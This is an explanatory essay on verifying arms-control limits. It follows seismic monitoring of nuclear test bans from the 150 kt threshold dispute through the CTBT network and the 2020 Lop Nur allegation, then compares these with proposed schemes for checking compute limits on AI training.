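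Seismologists funded by the military could still disagree with it. *Oral history interview with Charles B. Archambeau* (1998) covers both Vela's effect on his career and his advocacy of a test ban. But those who argued publicly that monitoring worked could meet opposition from the agency that funded their field. A seismologist interviewed in Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, who took part in at least five hearings during the congressional debates of the 1980s, remembered "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at DARPA. Seismologists could often publish unwelcome conclusions, but the government decided whether to act on them.

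### Why the limit was 150 kilotons

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which forbids underground nuclear tests above 150 kt. They had failed to agree on limiting strategic weapons and wanted their Moscow summit to produce some agreement. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a limit of 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 kt because he had learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower.

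Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, point out that seismologists outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of these limits. They think 150 kt was chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development and removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer conduct them there, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. The limit did not apply until the end of March 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test their next generation of warheads. The American warheads had yields of roughly two to seven times the limit.

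Seismologists therefore had little influence on the 150 kt threshold, but the treaty gave them a new problem. Stations around the world could easily detect and identify explosions that large. To check compliance, however, seismologists had to determine whether an explosion's yield was 150 kt or 200 kt. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River Test*, credit the treaty with focusing attention on this question and describe considerable research on it after 1974.

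### Hot rock under Nevada

American seismologists had relied mainly on tests in Nevada to work out how magnitude relates to yield. As the Office of Technology Assessment explains, the rock deep under the Nevada site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in East Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits P waves strongly, so the Nevada formula overstates the yield of Soviet tests.

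The United States had seen this happen with its own Longshot test. When seismologists applied the Nevada formula to the test's P waves, they got 300 kt instead of 80. Surface waves are much less affected because they largely bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh's formula for surface waves is log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1, where Y is the yield in kilotons. Longshot's Ms of 3.9 gives about 94 kt, much closer to the actual yield.

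For P waves, analysts subtract a fixed amount, called the bias correction, from the magnitude (mb) of a Soviet test before using the Nevada formula to estimate its yield (Y). For large tests, Evernden and Marsh give that formula as log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95. A small change in the correction makes a large difference to the estimated yield. The largest tests in Kazakhstan after 1976 reached about mb 6.2.

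| Bias correction | Estimated yield of a Soviet test at mb 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | about 630 kt |
| 0.2, adopted by the US government in 1977 | about 355 kt |
| 0.35 | about 230 kt |
| 0.45, preferred by Evernden and Marsh for East Kazakhstan | about 175 kt |

Evernden and Marsh arrived at the correction of 0.45 in two ways. They compared yields calculated from P waves and from surface waves for 33 Soviet explosions, and looked for the correction that made the two agree. Hot rock slows P waves as well as weakening them, so they also estimated the correction from the times when earthquake waves arrived at a station near the test site, as listed in Soviet bulletins. This gave 0.45, give or take 0.02.

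A third check did not depend on seismic theory. Uncorrected yield estimates for the first three years of Soviet underground testing showed no tests between 10 and 14 kt and a peak at 80 to 112 kt. This would have been a strange programme for a country that needed to develop primaries. A correction of about 0.45 made the pattern look much like the American one. This argument is weaker than the seismic evidence because it assumes that both countries designed weapons in similar ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

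### "Likely" violations

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. Seismologists within the Defense Department had shown in the early 1970s that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction, but the government had refused to accept their findings. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that a correction was necessary, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested.

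Van der Vink and Paine describe this as a cautious choice, meant to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh call it "bureaucratic fiat" and say the government never gave its reasons. Either way, officials had reduced the risk of missing a violation by increasing the risk of a false accusation. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

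The evidence for cheating was weak. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kt, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit, which is what random error would produce for any country testing close to it. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to excuse the Soviet Union, also found no evidence of cheating. In Evernden and Marsh's figures, five of the largest Soviet tests still averaged about 175 kt after the full correction, which left a small doubt. Evernden and Marsh expected some seismological detail to explain the difference but had not found it.

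In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the conservative Heritage Foundation argued that there was reason to suspect Soviet violations. It considered any correction an educated guess, but argued that tests at the same site could be compared without one. Such a comparison showed that Soviet yields in Kazakhstan had roughly doubled after 1978. If the later tests were legal, the earlier ones must have been below 75 kt, and the foundation did not believe Moscow would have stayed so far under the limit for almost three years.

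The largest magnitudes in Kazakhstan did rise, from 5.8 to 6.2, which by the Nevada formula means about three times the yield. But comparing tests with one another cannot show which of them exceeded 150 kt. The early tests may also have been small for an innocent reason, because the Soviet Union had carried out all its largest explosions before 1976 at Novaya Zemlya and its engineers may have worked up to the limit gradually in Kazakhstan.

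### Uncertainty as an argument

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials opposed to a comprehensive ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300 kt. In fact, at that level of accuracy a 300 kt explosion has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kt or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 kt or more. A government planning to cheat therefore could not count on errors in its favour. The next year the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely.

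More data from the Soviet Union would have reduced the uncertainty, and the treaty provided for some. Once it was ratified, each country would give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct area of its test sites, which would have let seismologists calculate the bias directly. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted the yield estimates, so the exchange did not happen until 1988. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet government accepted, but the Americans withdrew the offer after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 stations in the Soviet Union, while criticising seismologists for having no data from there.

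Those who wanted better measurement reasonably objected to relying on exchanged data because the Soviet Union could lie about its yields. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many experts shared this concern. President Reagan wanted to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. The speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kt. But misjudging the distance between the cable and the bomb by one metre changes the estimate for a 150 kt test by about 50 kt.

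The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could measure yields about as accurately as CORRTEX if the two countries used CORRTEX on a few tests to calibrate the Soviet site. Seismologists could also combine yield estimates from several kinds of wave. If the random errors are independent, combining n equally good methods reduces the uncertainty factor from K to exp(ln K / √n), so three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.5. In Nevada, combining three methods had reduced the factor to 1.33.

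The choice between the methods mattered because CORRTEX requires the host country to announce a test and let foreign engineers in beforehand, so it can't detect secret tests, which is the main task under a comprehensive ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that people in the government who wanted to slow progress towards a ban saw these limitations as advantages. This is good evidence for van der Vink and Paine's argument because it comes from the other side. Van der Vink and Paine both had a stake in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986.

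Their account also shows that supporters of a ban caused part of the delay. President Carter withdrew the TTBT from the Senate because he wanted a comprehensive treaty instead and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the smaller one. The Heritage Foundation opposed ratification even with effective verification because it thought the United States needed to test larger warheads. Better yield estimates would not have addressed either concern.

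In 1988 the two governments tried CORRTEX at each other's test sites. According to press reports, it measured an American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kt, an apparent violation, while Soviet seismologists put the same test at 140 kt. The American negotiator insisted the test was clearly below the limit. CORRTEX had performed within its stated accuracy, but by the standard Washington had applied to Soviet tests, the reading might have counted as evidence of cheating.

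The US Senate unanimously approved the TTBT on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had added detailed verification rules, including on-site measurement. The limit remained 150 kt. Earlier that year the administration of President George H. W. Bush had dropped the word "likely" and reported only that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. It also told the Senate that it would not consider further restrictions until the new rules had been in operation for an unspecified period. Since 1976 the United States had carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

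## The Group of Scientific Experts and the global monitoring network

While the superpowers argued about the 150 kt limit, seismologists from more than twenty countries were designing a network to monitor a complete ban. Their group grew out of frustration with one-off expert meetings, such as the one that the disarmament conference in Geneva (now the Conference on Disarmament) held in July 1973. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded afterwards that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted experts to work together continuously under a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed the idea, and on 22 July 1976 the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

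The conference asked the group to specify a monitoring system made up of a worldwide network of seismic stations, a means of sending their data, and centres to process it. It did not ask how much risk of cheating was acceptable in a treaty, the question that had drawn the experts of 1958 into politics. Dahlman (2013) writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that governments did not regard the group as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to begin them. They also confined it to seismology for political reasons.

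Governments named the group's members. Soviet experts missed the first session, in August 1976, but joined within the next three sessions. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman chaired it from February 1983 until its work ended in 1996. Such continuity was unusual, since most international bodies rotate their chairs. The group met for about four weeks a year, while hundreds of people at national institutes built stations and ran trials.

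Most accounts of the group come from its own members, who have reason to think well of it. Console, who wrote one, attended from the first years. Frode Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, wrote another with two colleagues at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute. But the group's designs closely resemble the text of the treaty, and anyone can compare the two.

The group had no budget for stations, so it relied on ones that governments had already paid for. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, traces NORSAR to a 1968 agreement under which the United States paid for a large seismic array in Norway, where the geology suits the recording of Soviet tests. An array is a group of seismometers. A computer adds their recordings together with small time delays, which strengthens a wave from one direction and largely cancels out the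 background noise. Some of the best instruments in the international network therefore existed because the United States wanted to monitor Soviet tests.

### Three worldwide tests

By 1978 the group had settled on more than 50 stations, an international data exchange, and data centres that would serve all participating states. For every signal, a station would report a few measurements, such as arrival time and amplitude, and send the full recording, or waveform, only on request. The technology of the time allowed little more. Console notes that telex lines carried about 80 bits a second, whereas today's network carries 36 gigabytes a day.

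The group then tried out its design in three worldwide exercises, each called a GSE Technical Test (GSETT).

| Test | Dates | Participation | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic measurements | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| GSETT-2 | April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Measurements and waveforms | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
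| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, with 60 countries taking part by the end | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request | Arlington |

The first test showed that the stations needed better equipment and common standards. It also left out the waveforms, which contain much of the evidence that distinguishes an explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union and its allies had preferred gradual progress, and for many years Soviet members had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, a little over a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed using waveforms extensively. Soviet experts visited NORSAR the following May, and in 1989 the group published a new design based on the exchange of digital data. Better computers had made this exchange practical, but the timing of the Soviet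 change had more to do with Gorbachev than with any of the group's results.

In the second test, four centres analysed the data and took turns merging their lists of events. The experience convinced the group that the final system should have only one centre.

A single centre had to work out which of the many signals recorded each day at different stations came from the same event. Analysts had traditionally guessed a location, then searched for signals that fitted it. In 1989 NORSAR developed a method called generalised beamforming, which works the other way round. A computer covers the globe with a grid, which in one version has 2,562 points. For each point and each moment, it calculates when waves from an event there would reach every station, and counts the stations that recorded a signal at the right time. If enough of them did, it declares an event. Ringdal and colleagues say the software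 from the second test could not have handled the third, and that this method provided the capability it lacked.

The third test handled about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system, according to NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), an assessment of the test's first year. In regions with enough stations, the network detected and located events about as well as theory had predicted. Elsewhere coverage was patchy, and recruiting countries had taken much longer than expected. The network could not yet meet the group's goal of locating events on every continent to within 1,000 square kilometres. Ringdal, who wrote the assessment, reported these shortcomings although he had helped to run the test.

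### Private seismometers near the Soviet test site

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the private American environmental organisation for which Paine worked, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and three around the Nevada site. The Group of Scientific Experts had not asked for such an arrangement. American university seismologists began recording in Kazakhstan in July, while the Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on its own tests.

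The agreement made it much harder to argue that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test site. It gave seismologists recordings from the region whose rock was central to the dispute over Soviet yields. But the Soviet government still controlled access, and when it resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The agreement also did not bind the US government, and the White House still turned down official stations in the Soviet Union.

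Working outside government allowed the NRDC to obtain access within months, whereas the GSE had spent ten years on a system that still exchanged only basic measurements. The GSE's advantage was that its members came from the institutes that would later operate a treaty's stations and advise their governments on the results. Neither group could have got far with the Soviet Union without Gorbachev, whose government opened up to both in the same summer.

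### What went into the treaty

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. The Cold War was over, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. These changes, rather than the GSE's work, brought about the talks. The opportunity might not have lasted, but the negotiators needed only about two and a half years, partly because they did not have to invent a seismic network.

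The conference decided in December 1993 that the negotiators should take the group's work into account, and in March 1994 members of the group presented their plan for the third test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) adopted the plan's main features for the seismic part of the International Monitoring System: 50 primary stations that send data continuously, 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request, and a single data centre supported by national ones. By January 1996 most of the proposed primary stations were already taking part in the test. The United States ran the Arlington centre until 2000 and then gave its software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

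The treaty's other detection methods offer a rough comparison with seismology. The treaty also includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that listen for very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere and 11 that detect sound in the ocean, so a technology could get into the treaty without joint testing. But few countries had experience with these methods, and Ringdal and colleagues say the experts first had to establish a common understanding of what each could do. The negotiators could skip this stage for seismology because of twenty years of shared work. They left out satellites, which were expensive and had limited coverage at the time, and optical sensors, which too few delegations knew enough about.

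Politics still influenced the choice of stations. China asked for an additional ocean station north of Norway, which Russia would not accept. Two NORSAR scientists then suggested a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also pick up sound waves from the sea, and both sides agreed. In January 1996 Russia complained that the network would monitor its Arctic test site more closely than the American one in Nevada. The five nuclear powers settled this by strengthening the network near Nevada and near Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. As part of this, a minor station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, close to the Chinese border, became a primary array.

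Under the treaty, governments decide whether a state has tested a weapon, and no international body of scientists has that power. The data centre publishes lists of events and can filter out those that look natural, but it does not judge whether the rest were weapons tests. Ringdal and colleagues point out that each state therefore needs its own experts to interpret the data, and that many developing countries may not have them. A government that suspects a violation can ask for an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes on a council of 51 states. Inspectors may search at most 1,000 square kilometres, which is why the group wanted events located to that accuracy.

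On 10 September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the CTBT by 158 votes to 3. It comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications were missing in February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna. China and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts about verifying Russian and Chinese compliance, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign-policy institute. The monitoring network already operates and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, but nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force.

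### Two small events near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament, the body that had created the GSE. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons.

The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February it added that the network had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, in the region of Lop Nur. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. This is consistent with its first statement, which covered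 only events with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, set out the American reasoning on 17 February. The Makanchi station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had measured an event of magnitude 2.75. The negotiators had upgraded this station thirty years earlier. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and that the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He would not say whether the government had evidence beyond the public seismic readings.

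NORSAR also found the signal. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as in an explosion. But an earthquake can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station records it. In a statement that Liang quotes, NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before accusing China. That is a reason to examine the American case carefully, but it is not evidence of what caused the signal. China would also be expected to deny testing whether or not it had tested.

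### How far the evidence goes

For magnitude 2.75, the magnitude-yield formulas give about 5 tons in East Kazakhstan and about 36 tons in Nevada, although seismologists derived them from much larger explosions. The State Department estimates 10 tons, according to SWP. A chemical explosion of that size would be legal under the treaty, so the event's size alone does not show a violation.

SWP argues that decoupling would raise the estimated yield to between 200 and 400 tons, which is more than permitted weapons experiments produce and so points to a nuclear test. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the yield is that large only if China hid the explosion in a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove.

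The 12-second gap is also ambiguous. SWP interprets the second event as the collapse of the cavity after the blast, but two jolts so close together can be ordinary earthquakes, according to the *Science* article *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). The coordinates that the CTBTO published put the two events about 60 km apart, much too far for an explosion and the collapse of its cavity. However, NORSAR warned that nobody can determine the location precisely, so the real distance could be much smaller. The uncertain location would also make an inspection difficult, because the treaty allows a search area no more than 50 km across.

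Satellite images have not helped much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez found no significant change between images of the site's northern tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the event. They add that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible signs.

A seismic signal too weak to publish can still come from a real nuclear test. In September 1979, Soviet engineers set off a nuclear device of about a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine to see if it would clear methane from the mine. NORSAR's computer logged the signal from 2,200 km away, but an analyst judged it too poor to publish, and the institute kept the digital recording for only a year. Its scientists found the log entry in 1992, after a Russian newspaper revealed the explosion.

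Today's network is better, and seismologists can improve detection further at known test sites by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier explosions there. Liang cites a 2020 report which suggests that this could reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* applies a related technique to data from that day and describes it as a way to find events that the data centre did not report at the time. But the CTBT bans nuclear explosions of every size, and no network can detect them all. A government will therefore always be able to allege an explosion too small for seismologists to confirm or rule out.

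Within that range, outside scientists can still say what the public evidence supports, and in this case it does not support Yeaw's near certainty. NORSAR's refusal to choose a side is credible because it has no obvious stake in the answer and has long published its methods. During the dispute over the 150 kt limit, seismologists had more than 200 Soviet tests to analyse and could show that the case for cheating was weak. Here they have one faint signal, so they can show only that the case is unproven. They also have no way to check a government's claim to know more than it is willing to publish.

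An inspection might settle the question, but it would require the treaty to be in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign-policy institute, says the dispute will be hard to resolve objectively without inspections, and that an American misreading can't be ruled out unless Washington declassifies its intelligence. SWP agrees that the evidence is inconclusive but still advises Germany to take the accusation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

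The United States has accused China of conducting nuclear tests. In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had been holding quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal amid doubts over its compliance with the test ban. The accusation has also prompted work on monitoring. On 30 September, the US government set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test.

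## Counting chips and computation

Because a data centre sends out nothing like a seismic wave, most schemes for checking limits on AI training start by counting chips. In what researchers call compute accounting, inspectors would work out how much computing a country's chips could have done, subtract the work the operators declared, and see whether enough remains for a forbidden training run.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out the scheme on which later proposals build. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit describes a "prover", a company or government that wants to show it obeyed the rules, and a "verifier" that checks. The prover may be cheating, but only if it expects to look innocent afterwards. With what later authors have added, the scheme has five steps:

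1. Chip makers enter each AI chip and its buyer in a register.
2. Inspectors confirm that the chips are where their owners say.
3. Operators declare the work their chips have done.
4. Inspectors check that the declared work adds up to roughly what the chips could have done.
5. Inspectors repeat samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.

### From the factory to the data centre

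A register is practical because few factories can make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies even tighter bottlenecks in the supply chain. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow the chips from the factory through packaging to the buyer, and whoever last held a missing chip would have to account for it. After delivery, owners would report every sale and every scrapped chip.

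Millions of chips left the factory before anyone kept such a register. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose asking governments to declare these chips and using inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find any that go undeclared.

To confirm where a chip is, inspectors can visit the data centre, read the serial number and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that needs no visit. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. A quick reply shows that the chip is near, because signals take time to travel. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could make another machine answer from the approved place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect the key well enough against a determined government.

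### Declaring work and repeating it

Shavit proposes that the operator keep a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in the order they were used, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the verifier repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one. Chips introduce small random errors, so the two will differ slightly even if the operator is honest. The verifier accepts the segment if the difference is below a set tolerance.

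A genuine transcript could still describe a different run from the one the chips carried out. Shavit proposes having each chip save, at random moments, a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The chip also stores a hash of the snapshot, a short code that nobody could in practice obtain from different data. If an inspector later finds that hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to the snapshot. The random timing prevents the operator from swapping in a harmless model just before each snapshot. The scheme requires trustworthy software and security features in the chip, which many existing chips lack.

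Few operators would show a rival their data and parameters. Shavit proposes repeating the work in a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre that both sides have examined and cut off from outside networks. The cluster would release only the verdict. Scher and Thiergart think it could take years of joint work for both sides to trust such a centre, because either might suspect the other of tampering with the chips before delivery.

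A dishonest operator could fake a transcript by presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from parameters produced by an agreed random-number generator. Baker and colleagues discuss another trick, called "glueing", in which the operator joins records of different runs. Only the joint is false, so a verifier who repeats a few random segments will probably miss it. Tests that need little computation can be run on every segment and have a better chance of finding it. For example, the verifier can check that the parameters don't jump abruptly from one checkpoint to the next, and that each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the most recent training data.

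An operator could also submit false "training" code that merely copies finished parameters hidden in the data. Inspectors could require the code to have the usual structure of training, in which each change in the parameters follows from a calculated error. They could also require the training data to be in a random order that the operator cannot choose, which defeats any trick that depends on a careful sequence. But random ordering does not work when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments on these defences and do not rule out new attacks. Re-running has been tested in the laboratory, but it is still far from a trial against a hostile state.

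Inference is easier to repeat. Inspectors pick some of the stored questions at random, run the model on them again and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues think inspectors can repeat the run exactly if the operator records its random choices, groups the questions the same way and uses whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences.

### Making the totals agree

An operator can declare ten runs accurately and leave out an eleventh. To catch this, inspectors compare the declared work with the hours the chips were running. This comparison is difficult because the useful work a chip does in an hour varies widely. Baker and colleagues cite rates from below 1% to around 90% of the theoretical maximum, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up.

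They suggest three ways to make the comparison. Inspectors can calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, assuming the operator worked efficiently. Inspectors can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, or check whether the pattern of power use fits each declared job. This last method is similar to recognising training from the current a chip draws.

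The first method depends heavily on the fraction of their maximum speed that the chips are assumed to achieve. A declared run of 10²⁶ operations on chips with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip working for one day) at 40% of the maximum, and 2.3 million at 50%. If inspectors assume 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the operator has some 580,000 chip-days to spare, enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors assume 50%, an honest operator who manages only 40% will appear to be in violation, because the run will use 580,000 more chip-days than they expect.

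Baker and colleagues would set the assumed efficiency high to avoid missing violations, but no higher than operators can achieve in practice. They suggest helping slower operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. Like the small correction that American officials applied to Soviet yields, a high assumption makes false accusations more likely. Here the verifier could reduce their number by helping the other side improve its engineering, although a government might not want to help a rival in this way.

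Repeated operations cause another gap. During training, chips often calculate a result twice because this takes less memory than storing it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips carried out 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations may be innocent repetition, but an operator could also claim repetition that never happened and use the time for something else. It could also hide other work by declaring one job twice, or by submitting code with useless steps that it never ran.

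Scher and Thiergart also propose a method that does not require these totals. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. One group is enough to run a model that answers text questions, but large training runs require thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The slow connections would also hamper lawful services that handle images or video, and they would no longer prevent large training runs if engineers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

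### Which steps are ready

Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each mechanism is and estimate how long it would take to develop. They assume that governments strongly want an agreement and that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade it.

| Step | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
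| Locating chips by timed replies | High | 2–4 years |
| Keeping training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Adding up declared work | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |

The steps that could start soonest mostly need inspectors, auditors and network engineers. AI researchers are hard to replace in judging whether a transcript is genuine or how efficiently a run could have gone, and these parts of verification are less mature.

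Baker and colleagues are more cautious about adding up declared work. They list unsolved research problems, including how to detect code and data designed to fool a re-run, and how to predict the best efficiency a given job can reach. Someone would also have to build the trusted clusters, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. Even then, they think methods that observe chips from outside suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

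Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and asks whether each could have an equivalent for AI. The agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It compares what states report with what its inspectors find and what it learns from other sources, so a false report has to agree with two other kinds of evidence to escape detection.

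The closest parallel to a chip register is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemises all its material. Krawec rates the feasibility of an equivalent for data centres as low, while Scher and Thiergart rate a chip register as highly feasible. The two ratings measure different things, since anyone can draw up a list of chips but no international body has the authority to demand one. Krawec gives the highest rating to a public database of news, company announcements, research papers and shipping records, because independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or state. Such a database could help inspectors choose where to look, but it would reveal little about what chips are computing.

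The nuclear comparison is also limited because a finished computation leaves no material behind. Inspectors can weigh uranium long after an operator has reported it, but to check a past computation they depend on records that the operator or its equipment made at the time.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations. NVIDIA's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run at the limit therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

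Each chip needs roughly a kilowatt, including cooling and other equipment, so the site would draw about 30 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A 10 MW data centre could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but its rows of cooling towers would look odd on such a small building. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all of those above 10 MW and missed all four below. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

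Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the number of operations used in training, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Whether a satellite would help verify compliance depends largely on where the cap is set.

| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Visible from space on a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | Unlikely |
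| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 30 MW | Yes, unless concealed |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 300 MW | Yes, and hard to conceal |

A government that wanted to hide the run of 10²⁶ operations could spread the chips over six sites of about 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Training across several sites is less efficient, but they think a state would readily pay 30% more to avoid discovery. The government could also train more slowly. About 7,900 chips could finish the run in a year, and they would draw less than 10 MW even at a single site.

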